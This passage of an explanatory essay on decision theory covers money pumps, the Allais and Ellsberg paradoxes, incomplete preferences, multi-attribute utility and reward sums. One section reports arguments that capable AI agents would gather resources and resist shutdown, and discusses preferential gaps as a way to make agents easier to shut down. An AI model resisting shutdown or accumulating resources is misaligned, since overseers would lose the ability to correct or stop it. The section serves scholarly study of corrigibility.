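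The dean could repeat any offer the academic refuses. This works against an academic who looks ahead, but only if they expect to choose sensibly even after making a mistake, and Gustafsson thinks that is too much to assume. In a better pump, the dean asks for the money first. For $20, the academic can keep A and hear no more offers. Otherwise, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge and, if the academic refuses, to swap A for C at no charge. The academic would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is in effect a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

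The argument still assumes that the academic knows the whole scheme, will pay something to get what they prefer, and chooses at each step by looking only at what can still happen. One can also object that being open to exploitation does no harm if nobody exploits it. For example, majority voting can give a company's board cyclic preferences, yet companies survive this. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. That is a good reply if the question is what rationality requires, but it doesn't show that every successful agent will have transitive preferences.

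### Independence and the Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that make trouble for the independence axiom. In the usual dollar version, each option's prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
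| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The first choice is between A, a million for sure, and B, which gives an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D. Set the utility of nothing to 0. Preferring A to B then means

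u(1m) > 0.89u(1m) + 0.10u(5m), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m).

But preferring D to C means 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m), so no utility function fits both choices. Savage admitted that he first chose A and D. He then listed the prizes by ticket number, saw that tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under both options in each pair, and changed his second choice from D to C.

How often people choose A and D depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the effect is fragile. Their manuscript lists 83 experiments, with 9,152 pairs of answers, in which the share choosing the equivalent of A and D ranges from 3 to 63 percent. In one experiment by John Conlisk, with imaginary prizes in the millions, 44 percent of 236 people chose A and D, while 7 percent made the opposite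 mistake of choosing B and C. When Conlisk presented the choices in three steps, 11 percent chose A and D and 17 percent chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment with real prizes of up to about $28, only 7 percent of 74 students chose A and D. In some experiments that divided the probability almost evenly between the best and worst prizes, around 40 to 55 percent of people showed the opposite pattern. Pooling the data, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that A and D was about three times as common as B and C with imaginary money, but slightly less common than B and C with real money.

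The drop in Conlisk's three-step version suggests that many people who choose A and D are confused and would, like Savage, change their minds. It doesn't show that all of them are, since someone may understand the table and still think that certainty is worth a lower expected payoff.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

The Australian economist John Quiggin proposed a theory in 1982 that allows for this. Rank a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's rank-dependent utility is

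u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent is sure to get at least the worst outcome, and the function r determines how much weight it gives each chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so the agent chooses A over B and D over C.

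Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a similar formula, risk-weighted expected utility, as a standard of rationality. For Buchak, r represents how far an agent will accept a worse minimum for the sake of a better maximum, rather than a mistake about probabilities. Reasonable people can differ about that, as they do in what they want.

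If Buchak is right, the booking program has measured the traveller's utilities wrongly unless r(p) = p. In the standard gamble, the traveller judged the expensive, on-time outcome exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best outcome, so the utility of that outcome is r(0.7) rather than 0.7. If r(p) = p², the two measured utilities become 0.49 and 0.04, and the direct flight scores higher, at 0.49 to 0.28. If r is the cube root, which favours risk, the connecting flight scores higher, at about 0.91 to 0.89. The traveller's answers are consistent with preferring either flight, so the program would have to ask further questions to find r.

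The main argument against these theories is another money pump. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² holds option A. A dealer will announce whether the ticket is one of the first eleven and, if it is, will offer to swap the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent would accept, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1. Holding A and waiting for the announcement is therefore equivalent to holding B, which the agent likes less than A. If its utility is linear up to $1 million, it will pay the dealer up to $9,900 not to make the offer, even though it could refuse the swap. Someone who chooses A and D but would refuse this swap has the same problem when they start with D and are offered the reverse swap.

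An agent can avoid this trouble by being resolute, which means planning to refuse the swap and then sticking to the plan. Gustafsson objects that when the offer comes, the agent prefers the gamble all things considered, and that acting against such a preference is irrational. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the agent avoids the trouble only by giving up the preferences that caused it.

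This answer depends on the claim that risks already run no longer matter, which a defender of Buchak can deny. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. After the toss she gives the treat to the winner. If risks already run didn't matter, she would want to toss again. A defender of independence can reply that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one. That seems right for the mother, but a defender of the Allais choices can redescribe outcomes in the same way.

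### When the probabilities are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961 challenges the idea that an agent's beliefs can always be written as probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 on the colours shown:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0 | 0 | $33.33 |
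| 2 | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $100 | 0 | $100 | $33.33 |
| 4 | 0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. The first preference implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. No probabilities are consistent with both preferences, whatever the utility of $100.

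In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit both, called maximin expected utility. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution, and judges the option by the lowest result. The last column of the table gives the values of the bets under this rule, assuming that the urn may contain anything from 0 to 60 black balls and that utility is proportional to money.

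The rule can be very cautious. Suppose the booking program can only narrow the chance of a disruption to between 0.1 and 0.4. The connecting flight's expected utility falls from 0.92 to 0.68 across that range, and the direct flight's is 0.7. Under maximin, the program books the direct flight, although the connecting flight is better across most of the range. A smaller set of probabilities would make the program less cautious, but the rule doesn't determine how large the set should be.

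Gustafsson also has a money pump for Ellsberg's choosers. Suppose someone will get bet 3 if a fair coin lands heads and bet 2 if it lands tails. Their overall chance of winning is exactly one half, because every extra black ball helps bet 2 as much as it hurts bet 3. After the toss, they would pay $2 to swap bet 3 for bet 4, or bet 2 for bet 1. But getting bet 4 on heads and bet 1 on tails also gives an overall chance of one half, so they pay $2 either way without improving that chance. Foreseeing this, they would pay $1 beforehand to prevent the offers. A maximin agent that judged the whole plan in advance would refuse both swaps, but it would then have to keep to that plan after the coin landed. The dispute is again over whether a choice may depend on what might have happened.

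### Continuity and completeness

Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet violate continuity by refusing to accept any risk of death for a second bar. The usual reply is that people do accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shop for candy. Gustafsson adds that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny, but admits that this is only "almost a money-pump argument", because the person does get some safety for the money. Giving up continuity changes the theory relatively little, since the other axioms still lead to expected utility, with vectors compared in dictionary order instead of single numbers.

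Giving up completeness changes more. Fishburn's funder had no preference between $950 and $1,080, even after someone added $5 to the smaller sum. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), calls this a preferential gap, which means that neither option is at least as good as the other.

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that the remaining axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, still give a utility function for lotteries. Like Fishburn's function for sure outcomes, it works in only one direction: if the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences in both directions, with p at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least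 as high an expected utility.

For example, suppose the traveller is torn between two ways of weighing money against lateness. The first gives the utilities already measured, so the direct flight wins by 0.7 to 0.6. The second gives 0.5 to expensive and on time and 0.3 to cheap and late, so the connecting flight wins by 0.65 to 0.5. The traveller then has no preference between the tickets, and taking a dollar off either fare won't create one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preferences for training AI systems because it hides such gaps by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them call the two incomparable.

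Someone might exploit a gap by offering a series of swaps. Suppose the traveller swaps a direct ticket for a connecting one for free, then pays $20 to swap back. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the traveller has lost $20. The traveller doesn't have to accept both swaps, however. EJT proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, which prevents the loss. A direct ticket with a $20 fee is worse than the same ticket without the fee, which the traveller gave up, so the traveller refuses the second swap. EJT proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its options.

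Gustafsson's longer money pump does force the agent to pay, but it assumes that earlier options don't affect what it is rational to choose now, and EJT's policy violates that assumption. The policy needs some memory, but that seems a small requirement for a program that already keeps a record of its bookings.

### Is the theorem empty?

The mother's fair toss raises a more basic worry. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact history the agent brings about and 0 to every other. The academic who pays $60 to go in a circle may like swapping contracts. Someone who chooses A and D may regard "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as much worse than plain "nothing". With utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, any utility below −9 for that disappointment makes A better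 than B and leaves D better than C.

A recent dispute in statistics depends on this point. With a counterfactual utility, the value of a result depends on what would have happened under another action, so a death may count as worse if the patient would have survived without treatment. Gelman and Mikhaeil objected in 2025 that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and leave an agent open to money pumps. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers that these utilities satisfy the axioms once an outcome includes what would have happened under each action. Both claims can be right because they use different definitions of an outcome.

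Gustafsson would limit redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This keeps the axioms from being empty, but it requires a view about what is worth caring about, which the axioms were supposed not to need. A designer can instead fix the list of outcomes before looking at any choices. Once the booking program has its four outcomes and the traveller's answers about two of them, the theory predicts that the traveller will choose the direct flight, and a different choice would prove it wrong. So the charge succeeds against the claim that an agent maximises some utility function, but not against a claim about a utility function over particular outcomes.

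### Must capable AI agents become expected-utility maximisers?

Some researchers have used these arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources, and that a self-improving system would remove them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the case from many results that it says all point to the same core mathematical structure. On this view, any agent that doesn't visibly waste things it values will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Many who accept this also expect such agents to gather resources and resist being shut down, since both help with almost any goal.

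EJT replies that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments could justify that assumption, but they rest on further assumptions that an artificial agent needn't satisfy, and an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

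Several readers of EJT's post objected that it defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly and attacks a claim few people hold. One reader argued that an agent that remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them will, after enough choices, appear to have complete preferences. EJT answers that we can't predict anything from behaviour without saying what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

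*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and a co-author, concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Wentworth had previously defended such preferences. In the paper's example, two people share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. The first ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and the second ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They do better by agreeing in advance that the first will sometimes allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy and the second will sometimes allow one from anchovy to pepperoni. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The example assumes that both people expect the same offers and that, without the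 agreement, they judge each swap on its own. An agent that could plan a whole series of swaps might get the same benefit without changing its preferences.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that losses from incoherence push agents towards pursuing goals consistently, even if no theorem guarantees that they will end up doing so. Grace is answering Rohin Shah, who argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. The emptiness charge supports Shah, because a robot that only twitches also maximises some utility function. The weaker claim is more plausible than the original, but the strength of the push depends on how often an agent meets situations in which incoherence leads to losses, and on how hard the incoherence is to remove.

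The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to make AI systems easier to shut down. An agent with complete preferences will rarely find an early shutdown and a late one exactly equally good, so it will usually have some reason to resist or seek shutdown. If it instead has a preferential gap between the two, small changes to what either offers won't give it such a reason. Wentworth's argument threatens this plan because an agent that filled its gaps would lose this protection. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the danger of agents interfering with shutdown is as general as the theorems behind it suggest. The theorems assume that the agent is indifferent to trying to interfere with the shutdown button when the results are the same, but an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent to disobeying them.

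## When can the utilities of several attributes be added up?

The booking program needed to ask only two questions to measure the traveller's utilities, because there were four outcomes and two of them had fixed utilities. With n attributes at m levels each, there are mⁿ outcomes. If the program described flights by fare, delay, departure time, legroom, baggage allowance and number of stops, with five levels of each, there would be 15,625 outcomes and it would have to ask 15,623 questions. If the utility of a flight were a sum with one term for each attribute, 23 questions would be enough, 18 for the three intermediate levels of each attribute and five for the relative weights of the six attributes.

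Whether the program may use a sum depends on whether the sum must only rank sure outcomes or must also be averaged over lotteries. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) distinguishes these two kinds of sum, which require different conditions. They are written the same way, and people often confuse them.

### Adding values for sure outcomes

When outcomes are certain, the condition is preferential independence. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if preferences among its levels do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose a traveller would pay $50 to shorten a wait from three hours to one in an airport with hard benches, but not in one with a comfortable lounge. The pair of fare and waiting time is then not preferentially independent of comfort, even though the traveller always prefers lower fares and shorter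 waits. Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every set of them is preferentially independent of the rest.

Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is enough for an additive value function, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), to represent the preferences, provided that the preferences are continuous, the attributes vary continuously and at least three of them matter. The condition is also necessary, because attributes with the same levels in two outcomes add the same amount to both totals and so don't affect which total is larger.

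With only two attributes, preferential independence is too weak to guarantee that values add up. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a $300 ticket with a one-hour delay and a $250 ticket with a two-hour delay, and also between a $250 ticket with no delay and a $200 ticket with a one-hour delay. If values add up, the traveller must also be indifferent between a $300 ticket with no delay and a $200 ticket with a two-hour delay. Someone who always prefers lower fares and shorter delays satisfies preferential independence but could still violate this condition.

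A third attribute closes the gap. Let extra legroom be just enough to make up for paying $300 instead of $250. By the first indifference, $300 with one hour and ordinary legroom is as good as $250 with two hours and ordinary legroom, which is as good as $300 with two hours and extra legroom. So extra legroom also makes up for the second hour of delay. Now start from $300 with no delay and extra legroom. That is as good as each of the following in turn:

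- $250, no delay, ordinary legroom (by the choice of legroom)
- $200, one hour, ordinary legroom (by the second indifference)
- $200, two hours, extra legroom (because legroom makes up for the second hour)

The first and last tickets both have extra legroom, so by preferential independence the legroom doesn't affect the comparison between them, and the required indifference follows.

The four outcomes in the flight example are too few for Debreu's theorem to apply, but they have an additive value function. Giving two points for being on time and one for being cheap produces totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which match the traveller's ranking. Like other ordinal values, these points only rank outcomes, so an average of 2 for both flights doesn't mean they are equally good.

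### Adding utilities for lotteries

For lotteries, the condition is additive independence, which means that preferences depend only on each attribute's own probabilities and not on how the attributes occur together. Fishburn proved in the 1960s that this holds exactly when utility has the form

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. Each scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst. The constants sum to 1 because the best outcome has a utility of 1.

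To see why, take two attributes with worst levels y₀ and z₀. One lottery gives an even chance of (y, z) or (y₀, z₀), and another gives an even chance of (y, z₀) or (y₀, z). Both give each attribute an even chance of its better level, so an agent with additive independence must be indifferent between them. Their expected utilities are therefore equal, and since u(y₀, z₀) = 0, doubling both sides gives

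u(y, z) = u(y, z₀) + u(y₀, z).

The first term depends only on y and the second only on z. Conversely, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent with additive utility ignores which values of the attributes occur together.

The same pair of lotteries makes a practical test, which Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, takes from the standard textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The traveller fails it:

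| Lottery | Half the time | Otherwise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or worst | Cheap and on time (1) | Expensive and late (0) | 0.50 |
| Mixed | Expensive and on time (0.7) | Cheap and late (0.2) | 0.45 |

The scaling constants are 0.7 for punctuality and 0.2 for cost, which sum to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 comes from having both, since being on time adds 0.7 to the utility of an expensive ticket but 0.8 to that of a cheap one. Panchal calls such attributes complements, and a multiplicative formula can represent them. A traveller who mostly wanted to avoid having everything go wrong would prefer the mixed lottery, and for that traveller the attributes would be substitutes.

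If the program ignored the failure and scaled the constants up to 0.78 and 0.22 so that they summed to 1, it would still buy the direct flight when the chance of a disruption is 0.5. But it would switch to the connecting flight only when that chance fell below about 0.29, instead of 0.375. Between those two figures it would buy the wrong ticket and lose at most 0.07 in expected utility. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer argue that sums often approximate other formulas well when more of each attribute is always better, as it is here. Still, a designer who knows roughly how likely disruptions are can check whether the error matters, which is safer than relying on the general claim.

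### Strength of preference

Analysts usually build an additive value function by drawing a separate curve for each attribute. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) discusses a study for the US Air Force that used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems. Smith at first thought that mutual preferential independence justified drawing the curves separately. Dyer answered that it guarantees only that suitable curves exist, and that the usual questions for eliciting them may produce different curves.

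A common question is which level of an attribute gives half the improvement from worst to best. In Smith and Dyer's example, someone values a life by multiplying the quality of their health (from 0.2 to 1), the square root of the number of years they live (up to 50), and a number that depends on how much they consume. These attributes are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked for the halfway point between health of 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, but the right answer for the additive function is about 0.447. Starting from 50 years of life, the person would give up 40 years to improve their health from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same 40 to improve it from 0.447 to 1.

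Adding the utilities of separate attributes can lead to bad advice. If an analyst scaled health and the square root of lifespan from 0 to 1 and added them with equal weights, 50 years at health 0.2 would tie with 12.5 years at health 0.6. With consumption fixed, the person's own formula gives the shorter, healthier life a higher utility, 2.12 compared with 1.41.

The question about half an improvement concerns strength of preference, but preferential independence concerns only which outcome someone prefers. Decision analysts call a value function measurable if its differences also show which of two improvements is greater. A measurable function can be a sum only if the attributes also satisfy difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute counts for the same amount whatever the levels of the others. This condition fails in the example because better health is worth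 more to someone who will live longer. Smith and Dyer recommend checking both preferential independence and difference independence.

Strength of preference is controversial because no choice between two outcomes reveals it. Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare two improvements in this way, he would ask what the question meant. Smith proposed relying on willingness to pay instead. For example, a doctor may find a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, which makes being in Los Angeles worth $20,000 to the doctor. But Dyer pointed out that adding up such amounts assumes that the doctor would give up $20,000 for the location at any salary. This again requires difference independence, along with the stronger assumption that every extra dollar has the same value.

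Measurable value is also different from utility, because comparisons of sure improvements leave out the traveller's attitude to risk.

### Why "importance" needs a range

An attribute's scaling constant measures the gain in utility from moving from its worst level to its best, so it depends on what those levels are. Cost may deserve most of the weight if fares range from $100 to $900, but almost none if they range from $300 to $310. The claim that cost is more important than punctuality therefore has no definite meaning without specific amounts of money and delay.

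In swing weighting, the question includes each attribute's range. The traveller imagines a ticket with every attribute at its worst level and decides which attribute to raise to its best level first. The traveller gives that swing 100 points and scores the others relative to it, and the program divides each score by the total to get the weights. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* describes the use of this method with lung cancer patients. If the traveller's points matched the utilities from the gambles, punctuality would get 100 points and cost would get about 29, giving weights of 0.78 and 0.22. Dividing by the total forces the weights to sum to 1, so swing weighting would not have shown that the traveller's utilities don't add up.

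Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example of what happens when people ignore the range. A buyer is comparing three cars that cost $16,100 (an Accord), $16,000 (a Saturn) and $15,900 (a Cavalier). The Accord has the best fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer considers price very important and gives it a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others. On each attribute, the worst of the three cars scores 0 and the best scores 10. The weighted totals depend on how far the buyer adjusts the weights to allow for the tiny range of prices:

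| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Without the full adjustment, the buyer gets the worst car to save $200.

The partial adjustment in the table is realistic. It corresponds to 0.62 on an index where 0 means that people ignore the range and 1 means that they adjust for it fully. Monat reports this figure for swing weights in the experiments from Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). The index was only 0.12 when Fischer asked people directly how important each attribute was, and 0.63 to 0.78 when he worked out the weights from trade-offs they made between attributes. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber also found too little adjustment in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights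 in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, with an average index of 0.34.

Monat concludes that people have stable ideas of importance and that analysts should stop trying to change those ideas. He would score each attribute on a fixed scale that reflects the buyer's wider experience, so that three cars with almost the same price get almost the same score. This would prevent the mistake in the example. But a fixed scale also has a range, and the weights are right only if the buyer has that range in mind when judging importance.

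Trade-off questions have their own bias. To find the weight of legroom, an analyst might ask what cut from the highest fare would be as good as going from the least legroom to the most. If that cut covers 40 percent of the value of the whole fare range, legroom gets 0.4 times the weight of fare. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, suspected that people start from the worst level and don't move far enough from it, so that the weights depend on which attribute they adjust. An experiment with 336 people choosing between apartments confirmed a significant bias. Asking two sets of questions, one built around the most important attribute and one around the least important, reduced it.

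### Are equal weights good enough?

When weights are hard to measure, one option is to make them all equal. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this for prediction in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). He found that weighted sums predicted numerical results better than clinicians' intuition even when the weights had not been fitted to data, and that equal weights did quite well. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as a regression that was optimal for the original sample. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, and equal weights avoid that error.

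This finding supports careless weighting less than it may seem. The method first puts the predictors on a comparable scale, for example by dividing each by its spread, so it takes account of ranges. Equal weights also work best when options that score well on one predictor tend to score well on the others. A traveller usually faces the opposite situation, because once tickets that are worse in every respect are ruled out, the remaining ones are better in some respects and worse in others. In the flight example, weights of 0.5 each would give the direct flight 0.5 and the connecting flight 0.75, so the program would buy the wrong ticket.

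### Rewards as utilities added over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is an additive utility function whose attributes are the time steps. The weight of each step is γ times the weight of the one before.

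Such a sum must therefore pass the same test as any other additive utility. Suppose a program books an outbound flight and then a return flight, and the traveller wants the same airline, A or B, for both. If each reward depends only on the current booking, the total for AA plus the total for BB always equals the total for AB plus the total for BA, so the two matching trips can't both beat the two mixed ones. David Abel and colleagues used an example with this structure in 2021 to show that some goals have no such reward function. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the general result that in any finite environment, there is some way of dividing strategies into good and bad that no reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce.

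The computer scientist Richard Sutton had proposed the "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. Their agent has preferences among lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for history A with an extra step t at the beginning. The fifth axiom requires, for every t, A and B, that

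[1/(1 + γ)](t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ)](t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]A.

Putting the extra step t first multiplies the difference in utility between A and B by γ. So if γ = 1, an agent facing a coin toss between A and B doesn't care which of the two has the extra step.

The four older axioms provide a utility function u, so the two sides have equal expected utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ and rearranging gives

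u(t·A) − γu(A) = u(t·B) − γu(B).

The left side is the same for every history A, so we can call it r(t), the reward for step t. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A), and applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences represented by such a sum satisfy all five axioms.

In their theorem γ may depend on the step, so the theorem also covers utilities that are not additive. For example, if γ = 0 when a trip is cancelled, later steps contribute nothing to utility, so their contribution depends on what happened earlier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had found a similar formula by assuming that past events never change the agent's ranking of possible futures. To get an undiscounted sum, they needed a stronger axiom, which Bowling and colleagues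 show is equivalent to setting γ = 1 at every step. A fixed γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) confirm in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

Each axiom rules out some goals that a designer might want. Completeness excludes goals that an agent can't compare, a restriction that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises. Continuity excludes putting safety ahead of everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues show that without continuity, rewards become vectors, as utilities do.

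Independence rules out limits on averages, such as a limit on the chance of being late. Suppose a program must save as much money as possible while keeping that chance at or below 10 percent. It prefers a plan with a 10 percent chance of lateness to a cheaper plan with a 20 percent chance, which breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan is mixed equally with a third plan that is never late. The chances fall to 5 and 10 percent, both within the limit, so the program prefers the mixture with the cheaper plan. Mixing both plans with the same third plan has reversed its preference, which independence does not allow.

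The fifth axiom excludes the traveller who wants matching airlines, because the first booking changes which second booking is better. It also excludes habits, the example in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), where consuming more today can change what the same consumption is worth tomorrow. Some researchers instead change how rewards combine. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with other summaries that an agent can update step by step with limited memory, which excludes some summaries, such as the median.

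A designer can often keep the sum by adding information to the description of each step. For example, if the record of the return booking includes the outbound airline, it is easy to write a reward for using the same airline both ways. This approach always works for an agent that satisfies the four older axioms if each step's description includes the entire history so far and its reward is the increase in utility that the step brings. But with m possibilities at each of n steps, the designer must again evaluate mⁿ histories.

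## What if the worth of one attribute depends on another?

Being on time adds 0.7 to the utility of an expensive ticket and 0.8 to that of a cheap one, so the traveller's utility isn't a sum of separate utilities for price and punctuality. If the traveller's preferences satisfy a weaker condition called utility independence, the booking program can use a slightly longer formula instead of asking about every possible outcome. With six attributes, this formula requires only one more question than a sum does.

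### Utility independence

An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among lotteries over it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose fares run from $100 to $900, and a traveller who knows that the flight will be on time finds a sure fare of $550 as good as an even chance of $100 or $900. If fare is utility independent of delay, the traveller will still find them equally good when the flight is certain to be two hours late. The traveller's preferences among all other lotteries over fares will also stay the same.

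Additive independence is a stronger condition than utility independence because it also covers lotteries in which several attributes vary at once. Utility independence allows a low fare to be worth more on a punctual flight than on a late one, as long as all the differences in utility between fares grow by the same factor.

Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a lottery with one prize, and so a condition on all lotteries also covers sure outcomes (Keeney, 1976, *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*). The converse doesn't hold. For example, a traveller may always prefer lower fares but become more cautious about gambling on the fare when late.

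Utility independence can also hold in only one direction. Most people prefer sunshine to rain whether or not they are carrying an umbrella, but they want an umbrella only when it rains. Weather is therefore utility independent of the umbrella, but not vice versa.

In the flight example, each attribute is utility independent of the other because each has only two levels. A lottery over cost is then just a chance of the cheap fare, and the traveller prefers a higher chance whether the flight is on time or late.

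### The formula for two attributes

Let y be the level of cost and z the level of punctuality, with worst levels y₀ and z₀ and best levels y* and z*. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The scaling constants are k₁ = u(y*, z₀) for cost and k₂ = u(y₀, z*) for punctuality, both above zero. Let u₁(y) = u(y, z₀)/k₁ and u₂(z) = u(y₀, z)/k₂, so that each runs from 0 to 1.

With punctuality fixed at some level z, u(y, z) is a utility function for lotteries over cost. If cost is utility independent of punctuality, it represents the same preferences as u(y, z₀). Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so

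u(y, z) = a(z) + b(z)u(y, z₀),

where a(z) and b(z) may depend on punctuality but not on cost. Setting y = y₀ shows that a(z) is u(y₀, z), which is k₂u₂(z). Therefore

u(y, z) = k₂u₂(z) + b(z)k₁u₁(y).

To find b(z), use the fact that punctuality is also utility independent of cost. This makes u(y*, z) a positive affine transformation of u₂(z). It equals k₁ at the worst level of punctuality and 1 at the best, so it must be k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(z). Setting y = y* in the last equation gives another expression for the same quantity:

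k₂u₂(z) + b(z)k₁ = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(z).

So b(z)k₁ = k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₂(z), and substituting this gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

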